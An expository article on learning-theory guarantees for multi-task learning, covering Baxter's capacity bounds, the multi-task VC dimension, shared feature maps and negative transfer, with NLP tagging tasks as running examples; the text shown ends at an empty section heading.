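# Task-relatedness guarantees for multi-task learning, and why they do not carry over to varied language tasks

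## What a task, a shared model and a guarantee are

Multi-task learning trains one machine-learning model on several tasks together, in the hope that training on each task lowers the model's error on the others. The usual alternative, single-task learning, trains a separate model for every task. Caruana (1993), in *Multitask Learning*, gave the approach its name. People have to write many training labels by hand, which is slow and expensive, so it is useful to make up for a shortage of examples on one task with examples from another.

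Whether the hope is justified is partly a mathematical question. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) and *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning* (Ben-David and Schuller, 2003) prove theorems about how many examples of each task joint training needs, and when that number falls. *Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks* (Bingel and Søgaard, 2017) states, without argument, that tasks in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, are usually so mixed that "theoretical guarantees no longer apply". Testing that claim requires knowing what the theorems assume and what they guarantee, because "guarantee" has several meanings in this literature.

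### Three tasks for one sentence

Three of the ten language tasks in Bingel and Søgaard's experiments show how varied the set is. All three take a sentence as input and return one label for each word.

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical class, such as noun or verb, from a list of 12. CCG supertagging uses a much finer list. CCG stands for combinatory categorial grammar, a theory in which every word has a type that specifies what the word can combine with and what results; the dataset has 1,285 such types. Sentence compression shortens a sentence by dropping words, so it needs only two labels, keep and delete. For the sentence "The old ferry sank quickly", the correct outputs could look like this:

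| Word | Part of speech | CCG type | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | `NP/N` | keep |
| old | adjective | `N/N` | delete |
| ferry | noun | `N` | keep |
| sank | verb | `S\NP` | keep |
| quickly | adverb | `(S\NP)\(S\NP)` | delete |

In the CCG column, N is a noun, NP a noun phrase and S a sentence. A forward slash means that the word combines with something to its right, and a backslash means that it combines with something to its left. So "old", with type `N/N`, combines with a noun on its right to form a noun, and "sank" combines with a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. A verb with an object, like "hit" in "the ferry hit a rock", has the type `(S\NP)/NP`. The list of types is so long because a single part of speech can have many of them.

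Training these tasks together makes sense because a model that can detect adjectives already knows their part-of-speech label, has far fewer CCG types to consider for them, and has a decent clue for compression, since a sentence often still makes sense without an adjective. But the tasks also differ in ways the table doesn't show. In Bingel and Søgaard's data, the part-of-speech labels cover 1,002 training sentences from Twitter, the CCG types cover 39,604 sentences from a standard grammar corpus, and the keep-or-delete labels cover 9,600 sentences from a Google compression dataset. Tasks are heterogeneous if they differ in label set, output structure or source of text, and these three differ in at least label set and source.

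### Training error, true error and the gap between them

In the theory, a task is a probability distribution over pairs of input and correct output. For a language task, the distribution gives the probability of each sentence occurring with each label. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. Part-of-speech tagging on tweets and on newspaper text are two tasks, even though they share a label set, because the sentences come from different distributions.

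A learner is a training procedure that takes m examples, each drawn independently from the distribution, and picks a function from inputs to outputs. For the language tasks, the natural example is a whole sentence with its row of labels, because words within a sentence depend on one another. The set of functions the learner may pick from is its hypothesis class. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and the hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of the parameters produces.

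A loss measures how wrong one output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss on the m training examples is the training error, and the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution is the true error. We can't compute the true error because we don't know the distribution, but we can estimate it on a separate set of test examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the true error and the training error.

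The gap exists because the learner chooses its function after seeing the examples. Given enough functions to choose from, one of them will fit the examples by luck and do badly on new ones. So the gap depends on the size of the hypothesis class. For functions with yes/no outputs, the right measure of size is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

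An interval on a line is a function with two endpoints that labels numbers between them yes and all others no. Intervals can produce all four possible labelings of the inputs 3 and 7. The interval from 2 to 8 labels both yes, 2 to 4 labels only 3 yes, 6 to 8 labels only 7 yes, and 10 to 11 labels neither yes. If the input 5 is added, no interval can label 3 and 7 yes and 5 no. With any three points, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. Thresholds, which label everything above some cut-off yes, have VC dimension 1.

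With d for the VC dimension, the standard single-task bound runs as follows, in the version that Baxter states as the starting point for the multi-task case. Take any distribution whatever over inputs and yes/no labels, and draw m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (32/m) · ( d · ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and δ is the chance one accepts of an unlucky draw. The square root is a ceiling on the generalization gap. It shrinks roughly like √(d/m), so a class with twice the VC dimension needs about twice the examples. Because the inequality covers every function in the class at once, it holds however the learner makes its choice. And there is no getting by without a finite d: Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*,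 showed that finiteness of this one number is the essential condition for learning a class under any distribution.

For intervals, with δ at 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.80 after 1,000 examples and 0.10 after 100,000. For a class of VC dimension 1,000, it is still 0.52 after a million. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 0.80 excludes very little. Real gaps are usually much smaller, because the theorem has to cover the worst possible distribution. Such bounds are more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows than for predicting an error rate.

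The VC dimension also covers only yes/no functions. Compression nearly fits that setting, but tagging with 12 or 1,285 labels does not. Baxter uses a more general measure, the capacity of a class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class within a given error.

### One feature map, several heads

Caruana (1997), in a longer article also titled *Multitask Learning*, contrasts two designs for four tasks with the same inputs. The first uses four separate networks, each with its own hidden layer, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. The second is a single network with four outputs computed from the same hidden layer, so each task can use what training on the others builds into that layer. This shared design goes back to Caruana, and Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, calls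 it hard parameter sharing and describes it as the most common approach to multi-task learning in neural networks.

Such a network has a feature map, which all n tasks share, and one head per task. The feature map has W adjustable parameters and turns the input into k numbers, called features. Each head turns the features into its task's outputs. Bingel and Søgaard used this layout, with a shared layer of 100 dimensions and a separate output layer for each task. Heads are usually small, but a task with many labels can have a large one. If k is 100 and a head computes one weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each label, the compression head has 202 parameters, the part-of-speech head 1,212, and the CCG head 129,785.

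The theorems describe the same arrangement in terms of sets of functions. Each feature map defines a hypothesis class, which is the set of functions produced by keeping that map fixed and varying only the head. Together these classes form a family, and joint training selects one class from it for all the tasks.

Caruana's *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* gives a small example of how sharing a model between tasks can help. Let A be a simple property of the input and F one that is hard to learn. One task is to answer "A or F", the other "not A, or F". When A is true, the answer to the first task is always yes, which gives no information about F, but the answer to the second depends on F. When A is false, the reverse holds. A network trained on both tasks therefore gets evidence about F from every input, without needing extra inputs.

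Caruana's simulated driving experiment had a similar result. The inputs were road images one pixel high and 32 wide, and the main task was to predict the steering direction. Eight further outputs covered things like the position of the road's left edge. The joint network's steering error was 0.058, 16 percent lower than the 0.069 of the best single-task network trained on the same images. When Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the images, the advantage disappeared, so it had come from the content of those labels rather than from having more outputs. Joint training made no significant difference on three of the nine outputs.

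Every road image in Caruana's experiments carried labels for all nine tasks, but Baxter's theorems assume that each task comes with its own examples. The three language tasks fit that assumption better.

### Three different promises

A theorem about joint training can guarantee a small generalization gap on average over the tasks, a small true error on each task, or a benefit over single-task learning. People easily confuse these guarantees, and most of the disagreement about what theory offers practitioners starts with that confusion.

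The average gap is the easiest to bound. Maurer (2006), in *Bounds for Linear Multi-Task Learning*, opens with a version simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the learner chooses among q feature maps and p heads, both finite numbers. For one task on its own, the gap is at most

√[ ( ln p + ln q + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m ]

and for n tasks that share a feature map, the average of their gaps is at most

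√[ ( ln p + ( ln q + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) / 2m ]

again with probability at least 1 − δ. The price of choosing a feature map, ln q, is now spread over n tasks. The price of choosing a head, ln p, is not, because every task needs its own. With a thousand heads, a trillion feature maps, 1,000 examples per task and δ at 0.05, the ceiling is 0.14 for a task alone and 0.07 for the average over ten tasks. No number of further tasks brings it below 0.059.

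That is a real gain, but it applies only to the average across tasks. On its own, the average bound would allow nine tasks with no gap and a tenth with a gap of 0.70. The single-task bound still limits the tenth task's gap to 0.14, but that is the same limit the task would have without joint training. Maurer acknowledges that the average form is a little weaker than the usual kind of guarantee and refers readers to Ben-David's work for bounds on individual tasks.

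A small error on each task requires a small training error as well as a small gap, since true error is the sum of the two. Baxter says explicitly that the single-task theorem controls only the gap, and that a badly chosen hypothesis class leaves no hope of a small error. For example, a compression model whose class contains only the function that labels every word "keep" has almost no generalization gap, but it is useless because it is wrong on every word that should be deleted. Similarly, if the features in a shared feature map suit none of the tasks, the bound on the gap still holds, but the model does about as badly on each task's new sentences as on its training sentences.

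Another kind of guarantee is a benefit over single-task learning, meaning a lower true error than training on the task alone would give, or the same error from fewer examples. Practitioners care about this most, but a bound on the gap does not guarantee it. The values 0.07 and 0.14 are only upper limits, so joint training can have the lower bound and still have the higher true error. Caruana raised this objection in 1997, writing that the bounds of the time were too loose to ensure that extra tasks help, and that one could construct artificial problems in which adding tasks made performance worse without contradicting the theory.

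The average error can fall while the error on one task rises, as it did in his own robot data. The tasks were to predict what a robot's sonar and camera would register 1, 2, 4 and 8 meters further on. Joint training cut the error averaged over the four distances from 0.125 to 0.117, but the error at 1 meter rose from 0.074 to 0.076. That rise was too small to be statistically significant. A real one would be a case of negative transfer, which is a higher error on a task after joint training than after training on it alone, and the improved average would not have shown it.

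Ben-David and Schuller give precise conditions under which their bounds guarantee generalization from smaller samples than the standard single-task approach needs. The journal version, *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008), does the same. These guarantees rely on a much narrower idea of which tasks count as related. Caruana, working before either paper, had no such conditions and advised people to try joint training to find out whether it would help.

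## 1995 to 2000: Baxter's model of learning from an environment of tasks

A hypothesis class has to be large enough to contain a good function for the task, but small enough that a learner can find that function from a reasonable number of examples. In the 1990s, experts usually managed this by choosing by hand which features of the input a learner should use. Jonathan Baxter thought that choosing the class was the main problem in machine learning and wanted to automate it. In *Learning Internal Representations* (1995), he proposed that a learner should choose its class by training on many similar tasks. His 2000 paper generalized the idea.

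A single task does not give a learner enough information to find features that suit a whole environment of tasks. Baxter's example is recognizing the handwritten digit 1. The ideal feature map for that task outputs "yes" for every image of a 1 and "no" for everything else, and a learner with this map would need just one positive and one negative example. But the map is useless for recognizing a 2. A learner can find features that suit handwriting in general only by learning from many characters.

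Baxter's main interest was in tasks the learner had not met yet. The 2000 paper sets aside the aim of doing better on a fixed set of tasks, because Baxter regards this as ordinary learning with a richer class. Yet most people in NLP have a fixed set of tasks, as Bingel and Søgaard did with their ten. Baxter's theorem for this situation is a by-product, and the paper omits its proof because it follows the proof for future tasks. The theorem still matters because there is little theory in this area. As late as 2015, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, could name only three theoretical investigations that went beyond linear models, and Baxter's was one of them.

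### The environment, the family and the sample

Baxter represents the environment as a probability distribution Q over tasks. Each task is itself a distribution over input-output pairs, so Q is a distribution over distributions. In a face-recognition environment, for instance, Q would put nearly all its weight on tasks like "is this a picture of Mary?"

The experiment in the 1995 paper used an environment small enough to list. Each input was a ring of ten pixels with a block of one to four adjacent pixels switched on, giving 40 inputs. The tasks were yes/no functions that depended only on the length of the block. Four lengths allow 16 such functions. Baxter dropped the two that give the same answer for every input, and Q gave each of the other 14 the same probability.

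The learner observes Q only through a sample, which consists of n tasks drawn independently from Q and m examples drawn from each task. Baxter gives every task the same number of examples mainly to keep the analysis simple.

The learner also starts with a family of hypothesis classes, each of which is a different guess about the environment. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), a short paper from the mid-1990s that Baxter posted online much later, gives the example of a family in which one class contains very smooth functions and another contains more wiggly ones. In a network with hard parameter sharing, each setting of the feature map's parameters defines one class.

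To compare classes, Baxter defines the loss of a class on the environment:

loss of a class = average, over tasks drawn from Q, of the lowest true error that any function in the class has on the task

This number is small only if the class contains a good function for nearly every task that is likely to come up. The learner cannot compute it without knowing Q, so it finds the lowest training error that the class allows on each of the n training sets and averages the n results. This average tends to be too low, because the function that fits a training set best does so partly by chance. The theorems give the number of tasks and examples that make the difference between the two numbers small.

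### The finite case by hand

As in the previous section, the learner chooses among q feature maps and p heads. When q and p are finite, the argument needs only two standard tools, and it proves Maurer's bound for n tasks, quoted there.

The first tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If N random numbers between 0 and 1 are independent, the probability that their expected average exceeds their actual average by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²). Suppose we choose one shared feature map, and one head for each of the n tasks, before looking at any data. Each of the nm training examples then produces a loss between 0 and 1. The average of these losses is the average training error over the tasks, so the probability that the average true error exceeds it by t or more is at most e^(−2nmt²).

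The learner, however, makes its choice after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every choice it could make. There are q feature maps and p heads for each task, which makes q·pⁿ combinations. The second tool, the union bound, states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any combination is off by t or more is therefore at most

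q · pⁿ · e^(−2nmt²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the ceiling on the average gap:

√[ ( ln p + ( ln q + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) / 2m ]

The feature map is counted once in the number of combinations, however many tasks there are, so its ln q term is divided by n. If each task had its own feature map, there would be (q·p)ⁿ combinations, and the bound for every task would include the full ln q.

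Suppose a feature map has 1,000 on/off switches and a head has 10, so that q is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and p is 2¹⁰. Suppose also that the gap may be at most 0.1, and ignore δ. Each switch doubles the number of functions, and at this precision each doubling requires about 35 more examples. A task learned alone needs enough examples for all 1,010 switches. With ten tasks, each needs enough for its own 10 switches and a tenth of the shared 1,000.

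| Tasks | Examples per task, shared map | Examples per task, separate maps | Total, shared map | Total, separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 3,800 | 35,000 | 38,000 | 350,000 |
| 100 | 690 | 35,000 | 69,000 | 3,500,000 |

Ten tasks with a shared map need barely more examples in total than one task. However many tasks there are, each needs at least about 350 examples to learn its own head. Setting δ to 0.05 adds 150 examples for one task and fewer than two per task for a hundred tasks. Halving the permitted gap to 0.05 quadruples all of these numbers.

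Maurer points out that a single-task learner can avoid needing extra data to learn the map only if someone chooses it before seeing the data. Experts do this when they pick features by hand.

The derivation relies on independent examples, losses between 0 and 1, and a list of functions fixed in advance. It does not rely on any similarity between the tasks. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the random variables to have the same distribution, so one task's examples can come from tweets and another's from newspapers.

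### Capacity and Theorem 4

Real networks have continuous parameters and so contain infinitely many functions, which makes a plain count useless. Baxter therefore uses capacity in its place.

Thresholds on a line are a simple case. Two thresholds disagree only on inputs between them, so if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thresholds 0.30 and 0.35 disagree on 5 percent of them. The five thresholds 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are then enough to approximate the whole infinite class to within 0.1. Capacity is the number of functions needed under the worst possible distribution of inputs, so it doesn't depend on which tasks the learner faces.

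For n tasks, the objects to approximate are lists of n functions, one per task, that all come from the same class in the family. The distance between two lists is the expected difference between their average losses. Write Cₙ(ε) for the capacity at precision ε. Theorem 4 of the 2000 paper then runs as follows. Take any n probability distributions over inputs and outputs, and draw m examples from each. If m is at least 16/ε² and also at least

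(64 / nε²) · ln( 4·Cₙ(ε/16) / δ )

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every list of n functions from a single class in the family satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + ε

The only condition on the family is a technical one that almost every family in practical use meets. The formula has the same shape as in the finite case, but with much worse constants. For the on/off switches, where the capacity is at most q·pⁿ, the figures in the table become 128 times as large under Theorem 4, so one task needs about 4.5 million examples.

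Theorem 4 does not involve the environment Q. It holds for "any" n distributions, whether someone drew them from an environment, chose them because they seemed similar, or picked them at random. This is because Baxter never compares examples from different tasks in the proof. Baxter imagines a second set of m examples for each task. If a function's training error is far from its true error, its errors on the two sets will probably differ noticeably. Baxter then randomly swaps examples between the two sets, always within the same task, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because both examples come from the same distribution. For a fixed list of functions, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the errors on the two sets can still differ noticeably after the swaps, and a union bound over the approximating lists extends the result to the whole family.

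Theorem 4 therefore does not fail for a mixed set of language tasks merely because the tasks are unrelated. For example, it still holds for joint training on ten tasks if coin flips decided every label in one of them. The learner will probably do badly on that task in training and just as badly on new examples. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the average error over the ten tasks will be at most slightly higher on new examples than in training.

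### Lemma 5: the requirement never exceeds the single-task one

Whether more tasks reduce the number of examples per task depends on how fast Cₙ grows with n, since the formula divides its logarithm by n. Lemma 5 gives the limits, for every family:

C₁(ε) ≤ Cₙ(ε) ≤ C₁(ε)ⁿ

The upper limit comes from approximating each task separately. If C₁ functions are enough for one task, then the C₁ⁿ combinations of them are enough for n tasks. The lower limit comes from lists that repeat one function n times, because anything that approximates all of those lists also approximates each function.

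Taking logarithms and dividing by n shows that the bound on examples per task is never higher for n tasks than for one, and at best n times lower. Baxter's *Learning Model Bias* defines the n-task gain as the number of examples the bound requires for one task alone, divided by the number it requires per task for n tasks. For the on/off switches, the gain is about 9 with ten tasks and about 50 with a hundred, and it can never exceed 101.

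The gain from joint training ranges from 1 to n. If the family contains a single class, the learner has no class to choose, so data from one task does not help with the others and the gain is 1. If every class contains exactly one function, all n tasks must use the same function, so joint training amounts to pooling their data and the gain is n. A network with a shared feature map lies between these extremes, and in Baxter's bound the number of examples it needs per task grows like k + W/n.

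Baxter's ring-of-pixels experiment agrees with the lemma. He trained networks with a shared feature map on 1 to 21 tasks, with 1 to 151 examples of each. In each of three runs of the simulation, the number of examples per task needed for good results on new inputs fell as the number of tasks rose. With one task, the smallest sample that brought the error below 0.01 had 111 examples. That many random draws include about 38 of the 40 possible inputs, so the single-task network had to see nearly all of them. The experiment favors sharing, though, because all 14 functions ignore the position of the block by construction, so a feature map that also ignores it suits them all.

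### Theorem 2: tasks the learner has not seen

Theorem 2 is the result Baxter cared about most, and it does need the environment. The learner draws n tasks from Q and m examples from each. Besides Cₙ, the theorem uses a second capacity, C*(ε), which measures the size of the family as a set of classes. Here two classes are close if, on average over the environment, the lowest true errors they allow are close. The theorem requires

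n ≥ (256 / ε²) · ln( 8·C*(ε/32) / δ )

m ≥ (256 / nε²) · ln( 8·Cₙ(ε/32) / δ )

and neither n nor m may be below 64/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class in the family satisfies

loss of the class on the environment ≤ average of its lowest training errors on the n tasks + ε

A class that contains good functions for enough training tasks will probably contain good functions for new tasks from the same environment.

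Baxter proves this by splitting the gap into two parts. The first is the difference between how well a class fits the training examples and how well it could do on the same n tasks if the learner knew their distributions exactly. The argument behind Theorem 4 bounds this part. The second is the difference between how well the class could do on those n tasks and how well it could do across the whole environment. Baxter bounds it with the same argument, treating whole tasks as the examples and Q as the distribution that produces them. This step requires the training tasks to be independent draws from Q.

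Baxter's model treats tasks as examples, so its guarantees require many tasks. For a finite set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ feature maps, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound lead to about 35,000 tasks for a gap of 0.1, and the constants of Theorem 2 raise this to about 18 million. Ten language tasks are far fewer than either figure. In 1995 Baxter called the required number of tasks "very large". He attributed this to the worst-case analysis, which has to cover every possible environment, and expected real learners to need fewer.

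Once the learner has met this requirement and settled on a class, it only has to choose a function within that class to learn the next task. In the switch example this means choosing a head, which takes about 350 examples instead of 35,000. The preparation takes about 12 million examples (35,000 tasks with about 350 examples each), far more than it saves on any single task. Baxter defended this on the grounds that a learner can do the preparation once, in advance, and that a feature map learnt from one task cannot be relied on for others.

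His own experiment only mildly supported this last point. Feature maps learnt from more tasks had lower error across all 14 functions, but even a map learnt from a single function did quite well. Baxter's explanation was that a network could generalize on one function only if its feature map already ignored the block's position, at least approximately, and that this was half of what the other functions needed.

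Theorem 2 also bounds an average, this time over the environment, so a class with a low average loss can still fail badly on some new tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit how often this happens: a non-negative quantity is at least k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Suppose the average of the lowest training errors is 0.02 and ε is 0.03. The average loss on the environment is then at most 0.05, so at most one new task in five can have a lowest error of 0.25 or more, though the inequality doesn't identify which tasks those are.

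### Why negative transfer is still possible

Baxter wrote that Lemma 5 ensures "we never do worse by learning multiple tasks", and added in brackets that this refers to the upper bound on the number of examples per task. The qualification matters because the lemma compares the numbers of examples that keep the gap small, and a small gap does not prevent negative transfer.

A toy case with two tasks shows the difference. Every input consists of two independent random bits, and the correct label is the first bit in task A and the second bit in task B. The feature map passes on one of the two bits, so q is 2, and the head copies or reverses that bit, so p is also 2. Separate training solves both tasks, because each network can pass on the bit that determines its label. Joint training uses the same feature map for both tasks, so it can pass on only one bit. If that is the first bit, task A has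 no errors and task B has an error of 0.5, the same as guessing.

The theory still favors joint training here. By the finite formula, again ignoring δ, a gap of 0.1 takes 69 examples per task with separate maps and 52 with a shared one. The bound is also correct, since the joint network's average training error and average true error will both be close to 0.25. More examples won't lower this error, because no class in the family suits both tasks.

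True error is training error plus the gap. Sharing a map lowers the ceiling on the gap, but it can't lower the best achievable average training error, because separate training could choose that same map for every task. In the switch example, with ten tasks and 1,000 examples of each, the ceiling on the average gap is 0.59 with separate maps and 0.20 with a shared one. Sharing then gives the better guarantee as long as it raises the average training error by less than about 0.40. With 100,000 examples per task, the ceilings are 0.06 and 0.02, so a rise of 0.04 is enough to cancel the advantage. Judged by these ceilings, the case for sharing is strongest when examples are scarce.

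For yes/no functions, Baxter also proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed per task, and it nearly matches his upper bound. With fewer examples, any learner will fail on some set of n tasks. But failing here means having an average error well above the lowest that any single class in the family can reach. In the two-bit case that lowest error is 0.25, so a joint learner that reaches 0.25 has succeeded by this standard, although separate training would have made no errors.

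Relatedness enters Baxter's theory only through whether some class in the family fits all the tasks well. Maurer later took a low average training error as a working definition of relatedness. Baxter noted that tasks can be called related only relative to a particular family, and the two-bit tasks illustrate this. Suppose the feature map passes on both bits, and the head can copy or reverse either one. One class now fits both tasks perfectly, so they are related by this standard. But the learner has only one feature map and four heads, so the bound is again 69 examples per task and joint training saves no examples.

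If a family contains every possible class, all tasks are related relative to it, as Baxter remarks. But any n functions then belong to some common class, so the joint learner has as many options as n separate learners and gains nothing. A useful family has to be small enough to save examples and still contain a class that suits the tasks, and somebody has to guess it. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020), an overview chapter from the late 1990s, warns that a learner searching for a small set of features in an environment where no such set exists will find only a poor one. Baxter argues for the method because the guess can be much vaguer than before, since it is easier to assume that some good set of features exists than to name the features.

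Baxter thought it was obvious which tasks belong together for speech and faces. He was less sure about medical problems, and warned that grouping too many tasks could do harm, citing Caruana's experiments. His subjects for further research included algorithms that determine relatedness automatically.

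## Baxter's result for shared features: how many tasks and examples it asks for

The bounds in the previous section depend on capacities, which can't be measured directly in a real model. For a network with hard parameter sharing, Baxter expressed the bounds in terms of the number of features, k, and the number of adjustable parameters in the feature map, W, both of which are easy to count.

Baxter's network passes the input through one hidden layer and turns the result into k features. Each head computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, so a head has k + 1 parameters. With 100 inputs, 90 hidden units and 10 features, the feature map has 90 × 101 + 10 × 91 = 10,000 parameters, including a constant for each hidden unit and each feature, and each head has 11.

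### Examples per task: k + W/n

In the finite case, a learner with q feature maps and p heads had q·pⁿ combinations to choose from. Theorem 6 of the 2000 paper extends this to infinite classes by showing that Cₙ is at most the capacity of the set of feature maps times the nth power of the capacity of the set of heads, with both capacities measured at a slightly finer precision.

Capacity grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If a parameter has a limited range, and small changes in it cause only small changes in the output, then roughly 1/ε evenly spaced values are enough to stand in for all the others. W parameters then need about (1/ε)^W combinations, and the logarithm of that is W·ln(1/ε). Theorem 7 gives the exact version:

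ln Cₙ(ε) ≤ 2 · ( W + n(k + 1) ) · ln(κ/ε)

where κ is a constant that doesn't depend on W, k or ε. Putting this into Theorem 2 gives Theorem 8. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of every feature map on the environment exceeds its average lowest training error by at most ε, provided that m and n are at least of the order of

m: (1/ε²) · [ ( k + 1 + W/n ) · ln(1/ε) + (1/n) · ln(1/δ) ]

n: (1/ε²) · [ W · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ]

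The condition on n doesn't apply to a learner that only has to do well on its own n tasks, because Theorem 4 gives the same m without it. With ε and δ fixed, the guarantee holds with about k + W/n examples per task and, if the features will be used on new tasks, about W tasks.

Multiplying k + W/n by n gives nk + W, which is about the number of parameters in the whole network. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (2022) interprets a similar bound to mean that each task needs enough examples to learn its own function if the features were already known, and all tasks together need enough to learn the features. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates Baxter's result with explicit constants, and there too the capacity of the maps is counted once and the capacity of the heads n times.

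For the network with k = 10 and W = 10,000, leaving out all constants and the dependence on ε:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total | Reduction per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 | none |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 | 10-fold |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 | 91-fold |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 500-fold |

A hundred tasks need only a tenth more data in total than one task. At around W/k tasks, here 1,000, the heads together need as much data as the shared map. Adding more tasks beyond that point does little to reduce the number of examples needed per task, because each task still needs at least about 10.

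Baxter points out two extremes. Without a feature map, the heads work directly on the inputs and the tasks share nothing, so W is 0 and each task needs about k examples however many tasks there are. If the designer instead fixes the weights of every head in advance, the k term disappears and the number of examples needed per task falls as W/n, because every example is used only to train the map.

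Real networks lie in between, and the ratio of W to k decides where. Baxter thought that ratio would usually be large, because someone who believes that a few good features exist, but doesn't know which, needs a large map to be confident that it can compute them. He also speculated that people's ability to learn a face from a single example would suggest very small heads on top of a very large map. But the opposite case arises easily in language processing. The head for CCG supertagging in the first section had 129,785 parameters. If every task had a head of that size, by the same parameter count a shared map of 10,000 parameters could save at most 7 percent of the examples.

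### The multi-task VC dimension

These figures are upper bounds, so a decrease in them doesn't prove that the number needed decreases. Baxter wanted a lower bound of the same form. Real-valued outputs complicate such proofs because a single example can carry unlimited information. He therefore switched to functions with yes/no outputs and extended the VC dimension to several tasks.

The multi-task VC dimension d(n) is defined using an array of inputs with n rows, one per task, and m inputs in each row. To label the array, we choose one class from the family, then one function from that class for each row, and each function labels its own row. The dimension d(n) is the largest m for which some array can receive all 2ⁿᵐ possible labelings in this way. For one task, d(1) is the ordinary VC dimension of the union of all the classes in the family.

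In the two-bit example from the previous section, the feature map passes on one of two input bits, and the head copies or reverses it. On the inputs 00 and 01, copying the first bit gives no and no, reversing it gives yes and yes, copying the second bit gives no and yes, and reversing that gives yes and no. These are all four possible labelings, so d(1) is at least 2. It is exactly 2 because four functions cannot produce all eight labelings of three inputs. Two tasks with two inputs each have 16 possible labelings, but a shared map and a separate head for each task allow only eight combinations. With one input per task, the heads alone can produce every labeling, so d(2) is 1, and it stays 1 for any larger number of tasks.

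Corollary 13 turns d(n) into a number of examples. If

m ≥ (88/ε²) · [ 2·d(n)·ln(22/ε) + (1/n)·ln(4/δ) ]

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error of any n functions from one class is less than ε above their average training error. As with Theorem 4, this holds for any n tasks whatever.

Theorem 14 is the lower bound. Take any learner that picks its n functions from a single class, and let ε and δ both be below 1/64. If

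m < (1/ε²) · [ d(n)/616 + (1 − ε²)·(1/n)·ln( 1/(8δ(1 − 2δ)) ) ]

then there are n tasks on which, with probability at least δ, the learner's average true error is more than ε above the best that the family allows.

The proof builds these tasks out of biased coins. Baxter takes an array of n rows with d(n) inputs each that the family can label in every way. A separate coin decides each input's label, coming up yes slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The best function gives each input its likelier label, and since the family can produce every labeling, it can do this for any pattern of biases. The learner has to find the direction of n·d(n) separate biases, and flips of one coin give no information about the others. Telling a 51 percent coin from a 49 percent coin takes thousands of flips, which is where the factor 1/ε² comes from.

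The two theorems agree up to constant factors and a factor of ln(1/ε), and Baxter calls the resulting bound for threshold networks "essentially tight". The bound is tight only in the worst case, because the tasks Baxter's proof uses to make a learner fail have nothing in common that it could detect from data. This is so even though one class in the family fits them all as well as possible. Tasks that resemble each other may need far fewer examples, but d(n) is the same for them because it depends only on the family.

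Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) proved a sharper version in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*. They treat the n functions as a single function of task and input, and use the VC dimension of the resulting joint class, which covers all tasks together. Up to constants, the total number of examples that is both sufficient and necessary across all tasks is that dimension divided by ε². The lower bound applies even to learners that may return functions from outside the family. If some choice from the family makes no errors, ln(1/ε)/ε replaces 1/ε².

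### Does the need really fall with more tasks?

Baxter bounded d(n) from both sides for his network, with hard yes/no thresholds in place of the squashing functions. Theorem 15 gives

d(n) ≤ 2 · ( W/n + k + 1 ) · log₂( 2e(k + h + 1) )

where h is the number of hidden units. From below, d(n) is at least d(1)/n, rounded down, because one can deal out an array that works for one task among n rows. It's also at least k + 1, the VC dimension of a head on fixed features. For d(1) Baxter uses a lower bound by Peter Bartlett, which comes to 9,406 for the network with 10,000 map parameters.

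| Tasks | d(n) is at least | d(n) is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,406 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 940 | 18,400 |
| 100 | 94 | 2,020 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 382 |

The ranges are wide, but those for 1 and 100 tasks don't overlap, so d(n) falls. At 1,000 tasks it is at least 24 times smaller than at one task.

The fall in examples per task depends on the kind of network. Aliakbarpour and colleagues worked out the case where every feature is a weighted sum of the inputs and each head is a threshold on a weighted sum of the features. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, W is again 10,000 and k + W/n again gives 10,010 for a single task, but a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, so a task on its own has only 1,001 parameters to learn. Aliakbarpour and colleagues showed that the requirement per task stays at that level until there are more tasks than features, and only then falls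 in proportion to k + W/n. So with this network, training ten tasks together doesn't give the tenfold reduction in the first table, and each task needs as many examples as it would if trained alone.

### What the bounds give in numbers

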